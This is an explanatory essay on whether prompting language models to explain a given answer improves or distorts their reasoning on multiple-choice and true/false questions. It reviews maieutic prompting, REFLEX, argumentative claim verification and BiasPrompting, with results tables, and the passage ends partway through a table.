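# Does asking a language model to explain a given answer improve or distort its reasoning on multiple-choice questions?

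## Explaining a given answer versus inferring one

In abductive generation, a user gives a large language model a question and one of the candidate answers, then asks why that answer is correct. Since 2022, researchers have used the resulting explanations to raise accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, to estimate how confident a model should be, and to make training data for other models. However, a model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

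Multiple-choice questions are useful for studying this practice because each lists its answer options, and usually only one is correct. A researcher can ask a model to explain the correct option, then an incorrect one, and compare the two explanations. Here, "explanation" means any text a model writes to support an answer, whether before or after giving it.

### From four options to one letter

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of these steps:

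p(w1, w2, w3 | prompt) = p(w1 | prompt) × p(w2 | prompt, w1) × p(w3 | prompt, w1, w2)

and so on for longer passages. The formula makes no distinction between words that a person typed and words that the model produced a moment earlier. Both belong to the text so far, and both shift the probabilities of whatever comes next.

A multiple-choice question might ask which of these planets has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Venus. The correct answer is B. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes two common ways to get a model's choice. Early evaluations attached each option to the question separately and compared the scores. Many benchmarks now print all the options in the prompt and ask for the letter, so the answer depends on the probabilities of A, B, C and D at a single position. In the models the paper examined, a small set of attention heads (components that move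 information from one position in the text to another) drove the choice of letter, and the chosen letter's probability rose in the later layers.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as these answered easy science questions. A probe could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the cue for an answer appeared. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, probes at that line break could still identify the winning text but not its letter, which emerged later. The models were small and the questions easy, but a model may have something close to a choice in place before it writes any explanation.

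The model predicts its next words from everything in the prompt, including anything said about the answer. If the prompt ends with "The answer is C, because", the most likely continuations are reasons for choosing Mars, since sentences that begin this way in training text nearly always go on to support the stated answer. The model may well have learned the length of Jupiter's day, but nothing in that half-sentence requires it to use that fact.

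### Four prompt formats

In the *answer only* format, the model reads the question and its options and writes the letter of its answer. In *explain then answer*, it writes its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the letter. *Answer then explain* reverses the order. In *explain a given answer*, the user supplies the letter ("The correct answer is B. Explain why.") and the model writes only the reasons.

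*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the four. In its notation, X is the question with its options, Y is the answer and R is the reasons. X→Y means answering only, X→RY means explaining and then answering, and XY*→R means explaining a given answer, where the star marks the answer as correct. On 308 exam-style questions with five options, GPT-4 scored 60.7% when it answered directly and 63.3% when it reasoned first. On 1,524 harder clinical cases, it scored about the same either way (67.3% and 67.1%).

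When the prompt gives the answer, the model's accuracy at choosing one can't be measured, so Chen and colleagues had people with graduate degrees in medicine or healthcare rate 30 of GPT-4's explanations. The explanations averaged 4.45 for correctness but only 3.35 for completeness, which meant justifying why every option was right or wrong. Even when given the right answer, the model made true statements more reliably than it fully explained why the other options were wrong. Thirty explanations from a 2023 model are weak evidence, but the gap matters because answering a multiple-choice question mostly means ruling out the wrong options.

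These formats are older than today's models. In *e-SNLI* (2018), one network predicted a label and then explained it, while others explained first. In a manual check of 100 outputs, a larger share of the explanations were correct when they came first. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) classifies predict-then-explain as a post-hoc method because the explanation depends on the label.

A model generates an answer-blind explanation E from the question Q alone, p(E|Q), and an answer-conditioned explanation from the question and an answer A, p(E|Q,A). Answer-then-explain prompts and prompts to explain a given answer both draw on p(E|Q,A), because the model conditions on the answer letter in the same way once it is in the text. The two differ in who picks A. A model writing its own letter usually picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, while a user can supply any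 answer, including a wrong one.

One-sided justification means asking the model to explain a single option. All-options justification means asking it to explain every option and then comparing them.

### What "abductive" means

The word "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. For example, a browser shows an error page, and a dead connection would make that unsurprising, so there is reason to suspect that the connection is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains that Peirce placed this step at the stage where people think up theories, with testing to follow. It also relays Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise,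 so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. The schema can therefore supply a reason to take A seriously, but it can't be the source of A.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, which involves comparing hypotheses. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, says that one infers the "best of the available competing explanations, when the best one is sufficiently good". This requires competing explanations, and a reasoner may infer nothing if none of them is good enough. Lipton also separates the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. He argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. That guide is suspect when a language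 model writes the explanation, because the model can very easily produce detail, apparent mechanism and a confident tone.

His account of contrast applies directly to multiple choice. People seldom ask simply "why P?"; they ask "why P rather than Q?", and a good answer names a cause that made the difference. Untreated syphilis explains why Smith developed a certain form of paralysis rather than Jones, who had no syphilis, but not why Smith developed it rather than Doe, who also had untreated syphilis. In a multiple-choice question, the other options serve as Q. "Mars is a small planet, so a point on its surface has less far to travel in one turn" is true and sounds like a reason, but it does not show that Mars turns faster than Jupiter.

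Language-model researchers adopted the word "abduction" without agreeing on what it means. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 60 papers and found that some use it for writing hypotheses and others for choosing among hypotheses already listed. They propose calling both abduction but treating generation and selection as separate stages. The confusion has led to conflicting assessments. One survey they cite ranks abduction as the easiest kind of reasoning for language models, while another assessment finds that models struggle with abduction and do well at deduction.

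Both stages go back to Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. In their standard example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open, goes to work and comes home to a mess, which a thief would explain. They built about 20,000 such pairs of observations and set two tasks, choosing the more plausible of two explanations and writing one. For choosing, they used Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis proportional to how well it predicts the later observation, multiplied by how plausible it was given the earlier one. An explanation that predicts the mess well can still be improbable if it was implausible given the open window.

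The best model of 2019 chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. That gap has since closed, with Gemini-3.8-Flash getting 94% right on 50 items sampled from the same data in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). Written explanations are harder to score, because several hypotheses can fit the same facts. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-examined four other abduction benchmarks and found that scoring against a single reference answer marked around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong.

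Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, took the term "abductive generation" from Bhagavatula and colleagues and narrowed it. Their method has the model justify both True and False for the same statement. Each prompt gives the statement and a label and ends with "because", as in "War cannot have a tie? True, because", and the model completes the sentence. They write that the model must "post-hoc rationalize" each label.

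In Peirce's terms, the label "True" takes the place of the surprising fact, and the model supplies a hypothesis that would make it a matter of course. This is a kind of abduction, except that nobody observed the fact. Lipton discusses a similar-looking circle, in which an astronomer explains the red shift in a star's light by the star's recession and then cites the red shift as evidence that the star is receding. He calls this circle benign, and it is, because the astronomer measured the red shift independently. When a user asks why Mars has the shortest day, the explanation is based on the assumption that Mars is the answer. Citing that explanation as a reason to choose Mars is also circular, but there is no measurement to support it.

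*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) uses "abduction" in a different sense, in which the options are the observed fact and the question is the hypothesis. The researchers showed four models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) only the options, without the question. In 11 of 12 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test sets did not seem to be the reason, because prompts that could be answered only from memory hardly ever beat the baseline. To test whether the models were instead working out the missing question, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it.

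Accuracy was close to that of the options-only prompt on two of the three benchmarks, but the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, so guessing the question explains at most part of the options-only accuracy. Of 43 answerable questions that LLaMA-2 wrote before picking the correct option, 42% matched the original in meaning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) repeats the options-only prompt with a chain of thought added, and *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a version of it to look for flawed benchmark questions.

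These experiments don't test the effect of explaining a given answer, because the model is never given one. They do point to a risk in such tests, though. If the options alone can reveal the correct answer, a model can choose and defend it with little help from the question.

### Whether the reasoning could have ended elsewhere

Rationalisation means explaining a conclusion that was settled beforehand and that the explanation could not have changed. Inference means reaching a conclusion through reasoning that could have led to a different one. The difference is whether, with the same question and procedure, the conclusion could have changed if other considerations had come up in the reasoning.

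Reasoning before answering appears to pass this test, because what the model writes can change its answer. A model that initially leans towards Mars can still choose B after writing that Jupiter rotates in ten hours. Explaining a given answer fails the test because the prompt fixes the answer as C, whatever the model writes. The model could object that C is wrong, but it would then no longer be doing what the prompt asked. The test is close to what researchers call faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's answer. An explanation of an answer supplied by the user is unfaithful in this sense because it never states that the user determined the answer.

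Explaining a given answer can still involve inference. A mathematician who knows that a theorem is true and works back from it can find a proof as good as any other, even though starting from a fixed conclusion resembles rationalisation. A reader can check every step without knowing where the mathematician began, and a false theorem would have no valid proof. The mathematician already knows that the theorem is true, but still has to work out why, and the search might end in one proof, another, or none. Similarly, a model that explains an answer from a reliable answer key may be inferring the reasons perfectly well, though it is not finding out whether the key is right.

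When a lawyer's firm assigns her a side, her closing speech is rationalisation, because it could not have ended by asking for the opposite verdict. The trial as a whole could end in either verdict, because it also has a second lawyer and a judge who may decide for either side. The test therefore gives different results for a part and for the whole, so it is useful only once we specify which one we are examining. One-sided justification resembles the single speech, while all-options justification is more like the trial, provided that the final comparison can favour any option and does not just repeat a preference the model had at the start.

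The hardest case to classify is a chain of thought that the model writes after it has in effect chosen its answer. The reasoning is rationalisation if the model would have printed the same letter whatever the reasoning contained, even though the letter comes last, as it would in inference. Wong and colleagues' probing results make this plausible but do not establish it, because their models wrote no reasoning. A choice that a probe can detect after the last option might still change over a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Testing this requires an intervention, such as cutting or corrupting the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

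Even then, the answer may have changed because of the reasoning's length rather than its content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. The extra tokens apparently give the network more steps to compute, regardless of their content. A fair version of the counterfactual test therefore has to vary the content of the reasoning while keeping its length constant.

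"Could have ended elsewhere" also comes in degrees. One experiment in *AbductionBench* gives models evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and has them name a culprit after each. They are free to change their minds every time, and they rarely do. (Some of the first guesses will simply have been right.)

### What an explanation is worth as evidence

An argument can fail the counterfactual test and still be good evidence. The mathematician knew where the proof had to end, but the proof is still good evidence because a false theorem would not have had one. Outside mathematics too, **an explanation is evidence for an option only to the extent that it would have been harder to write for a false one.** If it would have been just as easy, a reader learns nothing about the answer from it, however well written it is.

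Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a strong explanation should raise confidence in an answer. In a made-up example, option A on a four-option question starts with a 30% chance of being correct, and true options get a strong explanation 90% of the time and false options 80%. A judge, meaning a person or model that decides whether a proposed answer is correct, reads only a strong explanation for A. The chance that A is true and gets such an explanation is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that A is false and gets one is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The probability that A is correct is now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 32.5%, which is only 2.5 points higher than before.

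| What the judge reads | Chance of this if A is true | Chance of this if A is false | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong case for A alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| A weak case for A alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Four cases, only A's strong | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0032 | 49% |
| Four cases, all strong | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4608 | 0.4608 | 30% |

If the judge wrongly assumes that false options get a strong explanation only 20% of the time, the same text raises the probability of A to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. The assumption comes naturally from dealing with people, who usually need some effort to defend a falsehood convincingly. A judge who makes this mistake on every such question will report 66% confidence and be right about 33% of the time. Such a judge is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated or measured confidence doesn't match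 how often its answers are correct.

Another common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the only scores are "strong" and "weak", the real rates of 90% and 80% give an AUROC of 0.55, while the imagined rates of 90% and 20% would give 0.85.

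If the model explains all four options and only A's case is strong, the probability of A rises from 30% to about 49%. Most of that gain comes from the weak cases for the other options. A strong case is only 1.125 times as likely for a true option as for a false one, but a weak case is twice as likely for a false option as for a true one, so the judge learns more from a weak case for B than from a strong case for A. On these numbers, however, this pattern appears on fewer than one question in 200, while all four cases are strong on 46% of questions, which leaves A at 30%. The judge would then mostly learn nothing from seeing every option justified, though that is at least better than being persuaded to raise A to 66%.

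The four-option rows depend on the explanations being independent, meaning that once we know which option is true, the strength of one explanation doesn't help predict the strength of another. That is doubtful when one model writes all four. The model may write four strong explanations on a topic it is fluent in, and if it writes them in a single reply, it may strengthen one by criticising the others. Worse, it may write a stronger explanation for whichever option it already favours. If the 30% came from the model's own leaning, and the strength of A's explanation did too, then treating that explanation as new evidence counts the leaning twice.

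A more basic objection is that the calculation uses only the strength of an explanation as a signal and ignores its content. Language models don't use everything they know from the start, so writing an explanation may bring up facts that the model would not otherwise have used. For example, a model asked to explain why the answer is Jupiter may write that the planet rotates in about ten hours, which is directly relevant to the question regardless of why the model produced it.

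There is good evidence that recalling related facts helps a model reach the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using factual questions that mostly don't need multi-step reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions that received at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised the count for every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one question set. They then extracted the facts from Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. When they put the short list of remaining facts into the prompt with reasoning off, the model recovered most of the gain.

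*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) illustrates the same effect with the band Oasis. A model may have stored the fact that they played their first show at the Boardwalk in Manchester but fail to recall the venue when asked directly, then recall it after writing a few sentences about the band's early years. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that models do not do this as well as they could by default, and that the reasoning that works best for recall need not be deductive or even make sense to a human reader. If so, an explanation can help a model reach the right answer even when it is a poor argument for that answer.

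Jung and colleagues give two reasons for abductive generation, in which a model is prompted to explain a given answer. They argue that naming the answer can draw out an explanation the model would never have written otherwise, and that it makes the explanation more specific.

The objection is sound but limited, because none of the 2026 recall experiments gave the model an answer to explain. When the prompt names an answer, the model recalls facts that support it. A model asked to explain why the answer is Mars is likely to mention the planet's small size but not Jupiter's ten-hour day, so even true facts can lead it towards the wrong option. Some of the facts will also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the individual facts in the reasoning with a search-enabled model and found that reasoning with invented facts led to wrong final answers substantially more often. The risk is presumably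 greater when the model has to support a wrong option, since few true facts support it. If recall is the benefit, the way to get it is to have the model explain Jupiter too, so that the ten-hour day is in the text before the model chooses an answer.

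## Maieutic prompting, which justifies both True and False

If naming an answer makes a model recall the facts that favour it, one remedy is to name the opposite answer too. Jung and colleagues, who introduced abductive generation to prompting in May 2022, did this for true-or-false statements. They called the method maieutic prompting, after the Greek word for midwifery, which Socrates used as a metaphor for drawing out what a person already believes.

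Jung and colleagues expected the labels to draw out explanations the model would not write otherwise, but they did not plan to assume those explanations were correct. *Maeutic Prompting* (Welleck, 2022), a talk by one of the method's co-authors, gives examples of GPT-3 failing in three ways. Given "Smoke is not the source of fire", the model wrote that smoke is a result of fire, which supports the statement, and then concluded that the statement was false. It also judged both that one comes after zero and that one comes before zero. Given a claim about butterflies with three wings, it replied that butterflies have four, but it rejected "Butterflies have 4 wings" when given that claim separately. A method that takes its answer from a single explanation will repeat all of these mistakes.

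### From two explanations to a verdict

Welleck's worked example is the claim "War cannot have a tie" (Q). The prompt shows the model six solved examples, then Q with a label. After "True, because", GPT-3 wrote "Wars always have a victor and a loser" (E_T). After "False, because", it wrote that many wars had no declared victor (E_F). In a full run, the model writes three explanations for each label.

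Maieutic prompting then gives each explanation back to the model as a new claim, once as written and once negated. GPT-3 labelled E_T True, but it also labelled the negation, "Wars do not always have a victor and a loser", True, so its answers contradicted each other. It labelled E_F True and its negation False. Jung and colleagues call an explanation like E_F "logically integral", meaning that the model's more probable label is True for the explanation and False for its negation, or the reverse.

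The model wrote E_T as a rationalisation for True, but in this check it is given E_T alone, without the original label, and can accept or reject it. This makes the check closer to inference.

An explanation that passes needs no further work. One that fails gets its own pair of explanations, again for True and for False. For E_T, the model wrote "In any conflict, there is a winner and a loser" in support and "There can be cases where the loser is not clear" against (E_TF). Its verdicts on E_TF were consistent, so that explanation stays in the tree, while the supporting one drops out. The tree stops after two layers. With six explanations in the first layer and up to two below each of them, it holds at most 18. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the expansion rule the wrong way round; the main text and Welleck's slides agree that only explanations that fail the check get expanded.)

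The surviving explanations receive a belief weight, which measures how far apart the model's verdicts on E and its negation are:

belief(E) = [p(True | E) − p(True | not E)] / [p(True | E) + p(True | not E)]

If the model gives E_F a 90% chance of being true and its negation a 20% chance, the belief weight is 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64. If the model consistently rates an explanation as false, the weight is negative, which is equivalent to a positive weight on the explanation being false.

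A separate model scores the links between statements. It is a version of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, with extra training on sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Its verdict on a pair of statements A and B becomes a consistency condition:

- if A entails B: A → B
- if A contradicts B: A → not B
- if neither: no condition

The last step is a weighted MAX-SAT problem. A solver receives a list of weighted conditions, which may not all be satisfiable together, and marks every statement true or false so that the satisfied conditions have the largest possible total weight. The value it gives Q is the answer.

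In the war example, suppose E_F has a belief weight of 0.64, E_TF has a belief weight of 0.45, and every link has a weight of 1. E_T has no belief weight because it failed the negation check. These weights are invented, but the statements and the final verdict are Welleck's. A condition A → B fails only when A is true and B is false.

| Condition | Weight | Best assignment with Q false | Best assignment with Q true |
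|---|---|---|---|
| E_F is true | 0.64 | met | broken |
| E_TF is true | 0.45 | met | broken |
| Q → E_T | 1 | met | met |
| Q → not E_F | 1 | met | met |
| E_T → not E_TF | 1 | met | met |
| Total weight met | | 4.09 | 3.00 |

The solver therefore marks Q false, E_T false, and E_F and E_TF true. To mark Q true, it would have to mark false both statements that the model judged consistently. The second layer matters here because Q entails E_T, so E_TF counts against Q by undermining E_T, the reason the model gave for Q.

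*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes BeliefBank, a system from the same period that also used weighted MAX-SAT to correct inconsistent answers. BeliefBank needed people to write the constraints, whereas maieutic prompting takes them from text that the model has written.

### Scores in 2022

Jung and colleagues ran the method on text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, with three sets of true-or-false questions. Com2Sense and CommonsenseQA 2.0 test everyday knowledge, and CREAK consists of claims about particular people, places and things. Guessing would score about 50%.

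The strongest competing method was self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common answer. It assumes that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while errors lead to different ones. It doesn't check whether the chains are true or contradict one another, so a mistake the model makes most of the time becomes the final answer.

| Method (accuracy, %) | Com2Sense | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK |
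|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

On the development sets, maieutic prompting beat self-consistency by 11.1, 8.7 and 14.7 points. On the test sets, it scored close to the best models trained specifically for each task, with 75.0 against 71.3 on Com2Sense, 68.3 against 70.2 on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 85.3 against 85.1 on CREAK. On a harder part of CREAK, which pairs similar claims with opposite labels, it scored 77.4, compared with 75.2 for the trained model and 64.8 for self-consistency.

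Those are large gains, though from a low base. When asked directly, text-davinci-001 scored only four to ten points above chance on these questions. It also contradicted itself often, which left a lot of room for improvement by a method that works by removing contradictions.

### How much came from naming the answer

The full method combines explanations of a given label, a second layer of explanations, a negation check, an entailment model and a solver. Jung and colleagues changed these parts one at a time on the Com2Sense development set to find out which ones mattered.

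When the model wrote its explanations without being given True or False to justify, and everything else stayed the same, accuracy fell from 72.5 to 68.4. That was still 7.0 points better than self-consistency. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of maieutic prompting's 11.1-point gain over self-consistency did not depend on giving the model an answer to explain.

A tree with only one layer scored 61.3, no better than self-consistency. That version still has the model argue for both True and False and still sends the results to the solver, so writing a case for each side wasn't enough. The first layer contains many statements like "Wars always have a victor and a loser", which the model will affirm and deny in turn. The gain appeared once the model had a second chance to find something it would stand by. (A one-layer tree also holds at most six explanations instead of 18, so part of the difference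 may be a matter of quantity.)

Replacing the separate entailment model with GPT-3 lowered the score to 65.6. GPT-3 was apparently not good at judging how its own sentences related to one another, which fits the example about smoke and fire. The ablations suggest that most of the improvement came from checking the explanations, and that naming the answer added less.

Naming the answer may not have added anything. The Com2Sense development set has 402 questions, so 4.1 points is about 16 of them. If the two scores came from separate samples of that size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +10 points. Because both versions answered the same questions, a more sensitive test can look only at the questions where they disagreed. On that test, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if they disagreed on about 70 questions or fewer, or about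 one in six. That is not a lot of disagreement for two versions that write different explanations.

Jung and colleagues also used this development set for tuning. That probably favours the full method a little, because they would have chosen settings that suited it before removing parts. The comparison with self-consistency is much more reliable. It rests on about 45 questions and holds on all three datasets, and the full method did slightly better on the Com2Sense test set than on the questions used for tuning. The 6.9 points lost with the entailment model are between the two in reliability, with a rough interval of 0.5 to 13 points.

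So the experiment only weakly supports the claim that a model gives better explanations when it is given an answer to explain. The effect is in the predicted direction and may well be real, but it comes from one dataset and one model from 2022.

### True statements behind wrong answers

The negation check measures whether the model's judgments are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. If GPT-3 confidently judged "every war has a winner" true and its negation false, the false statement would go to the solver with a high weight. The entailment model wouldn't catch the error either, because it only compares statements with one another.

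Jung and colleagues had people rate the explanations that the solver had marked as true. Of those behind wrong answers, 42% were fully factual. Welleck overstates this result by describing the selected explanations as typically relevant and factual even when the answer is incorrect.

The figure means that someone trying to catch wrong answers by fact-checking their explanations would have found nothing false in more than four cases in ten. The fault in those cases must have been in how the statements related to the claim, or in what the model left out. In the terms of the earlier section on evidence, true statements supporting false conclusions were too easy to find.

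### Extending the method to several options

Maieutic prompting answers only true-or-false questions, and Jung and colleagues left multiple choice to future work. The obvious extension is to turn each option into a statement, build a tree for each, and add a condition that exactly one statement is true. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built something close to this, called REFLEX. (In a simpler approach, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bias, Less Bias*, have the model justify every option and then choose.)

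REFLEX prompts a model for reasons why each option might be true, and then for reasons why each of those reasons might be true, building a network that averages more than 350 statements per question. For "giraffes give live birth", the model generates the reasons that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then checks whether the model rates each statement as true and each step from reasons to conclusion as valid. Kassner and colleagues criticise maieutic prompting for omitting the second check, so its links may be ones the model would rate as invalid. REFLEX's links can also join several premises, which maieutic prompting didn't allow.

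The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, using a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that earlier researchers had trained to answer and explain. They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules the system obeyed, where obeying a rule meant believing its conclusion if it believed the premises. Consistency rose from between 86% and 88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

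This result complicates the case for maieutic prompting, because REFLEX has more thorough checks and a similar solver but no comparable gain. One possible reason is that the T5 model already answered at least three-quarters of the questions correctly and broke few of its own rules, while GPT-3 was close to guessing. If so, resolving contradictions helps most when a model encodes the right answer but gives it unreliably, and much less when its errors are consistent with its other outputs.

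A sample of 50 wrong answers inspected by Kassner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. About 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct. For example, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct judgement about deltas to an incorrect one. In about another 30%, the system lacked an important rule. Asked which organ a person can't survive losing, it chose a lung because its network didn't include the fact that people have two.

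### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the full maieutic method on a newer model. The nearest substitute is *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), in which seven models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, each wrote one argument for a claim and one against it. The paper also tested GPT-4o on medical claims. The prompt let the model decline if it found no convincing argument. The same model then rated each argument from 0% to 100%, and a fixed formula combined the ratings with a starting score for the claim. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument rated 85% and an opposing argument rated 70%, ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, which counts as true.

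When the starting score was the model's own confidence in the claim, accuracy was about the same as with chain of thought. A second layer of arguments brought no clear benefit, raising accuracy in four of the 22 pairings of model and dataset and lowering it in 12. In the 2022 result, by contrast, the improvement depended on the second layer, but the designs differ. Freedman and colleagues expanded every argument, without using a negation check to pick out the unreliable ones.

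They also ran a version in which every claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended entirely on the arguments. With one layer, this did worse than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 pairings. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical claims fell from 85% to 74%. Its direct answers evidently drew on information that was missing from its arguments for and against, or that its ratings of those arguments failed to capture.

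Some later systems keep the solver but no longer tell the model which answer to support. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, use Llama 3 and Mistral models to fill in the unstated facts that a logic problem needs. The model receives one or two established facts and writes a rule that follows from them, without being told whether the final answer should be true or false. It then scores the rule for common sense and relevance, and a solver checks whether the question is settled. They report considerable gains over existing methods on logic problems with some background facts removed. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) describes a related search that repeats this process and takes a majority vote among the conclusions. Both systems are abductive in the sense that they look for missing premises,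 but they don't explain a given answer.

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, moved part of the checking into training. They trained the model on the assumption that only some of the candidate explanations can be correct, which encourages it to separate plausible explanations from merely fluent ones. *MArgE* (2025) instead has several models build arguments about the same claim, so the verdict no longer depends on one model's judgment of its own text.

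Gains from prompting in 2022 are a poor guide to what the same prompts do now. An early study of zero-shot chain of thought, which needs no worked examples, reported an average improvement of about 36%. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) pooled results from newer models and found that the largest gain from chain of thought on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. Newer models often reason step by step without being asked, so the prompt adds less.

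The Com2Sense scores are also dated. *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, asked directly, got 23 of 30 randomly chosen Com2Sense questions right and Llama 3 got 28. Thirty questions is a tiny sample, but 28 out of 30 is 93%, about 20 points above what GPT-3 scored in 2022 with a tree of up to 18 explanations and a solver.

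## BiasPrompting, which justifies every option before choosing

BiasPrompting, which Vu and colleagues published in November 2025, extends the idea behind maieutic prompting to questions with any number of options, and does not use a solver. The model argues for each option as if it were correct, then reads all the arguments and picks an answer. They reasoned that a model given only a few words per option tends to find reasons for the one it already favours. Making it argue for the others might bring up facts it would otherwise miss.

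### The two prompts

The BiasPrompting paper gives the example question "Where would you find magazines along side many other printed works?", with the options doctor, bookstore, market, train station and mortuary. Without BiasPrompting, the model picks "doctor".

BiasPrompting first gives the model the question and a single option, "doctor", with an instruction to prove in one sentence that it is the correct choice. It then repeats this prompt for "bookstore" and each of the other three options. The model might write that doctors keep magazines in their waiting rooms, and that bookstores sell magazines next to books and newspapers. The second prompt contains the question, the five options and the five sentences, each under its letter, and ends with a blank for the answer. Only the bookstore sentence accounts for the "other printed works", so a model that compares the sentences should now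 switch its answer to "bookstore".

However, neither prompt asks the model to compare the options. The first leaves out the other options, so the model can't explain why the answer is a bookstore rather than a doctor's office. Lipton thought a good explanation should supply this kind of contrast. The second asks for the answer without telling the model to weigh or criticise what it has written.

Vu and colleagues print the full prompts for a different question, about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The intended answer is a bank. For "bank", the model wrote that revolving doors control the flow of people entering and exiting, and it wrote nearly the same thing for "library", "department store" and "mall". Only the explanation for "New York", which cites the Empire State Building, mentions security, so it favours a wrong option. The other four give almost no evidence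 about which option is correct.

### Results on three small models

Vu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, chat models from 2023 and early 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each. The five datasets cover everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps (StrategyQA), physical common sense (PIQA), working out dates, and judging what caused an event. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy for direct answering, chain of thought and BiasPrompting, in that order.

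| Dataset (options, questions) | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5, 1,221) | 65.1 / 67.1 / 66.0 | 50.1 / 49.3 / 48.5 | 27.0 / 38.0 / 38.7 |
| StrategyQA (2, 2,290) | 63.8 / 52.8 / 67.7 | 57.1 / 52.7 / 57.5 | 48.5 / 44.4 / 49.1 |
| PIQA (2, 1,838) | 75.1 / 70.5 / 74.2 | 64.8 / 63.8 / 64.9 | 48.9 / 51.0 / 54.2 |
| Date understanding (6, 250) | 35.6 / 32.0 / 40.0 | 37.6 / 36.4 / 40.0 | 20.0 / 27.6 / 23.2 |
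| Causal judgement (2, 187) | 53.5 / 54.6 / 62.6 | 53.5 / 49.7 / 55.6 | 51.9 / 38.0 / 51.9 |

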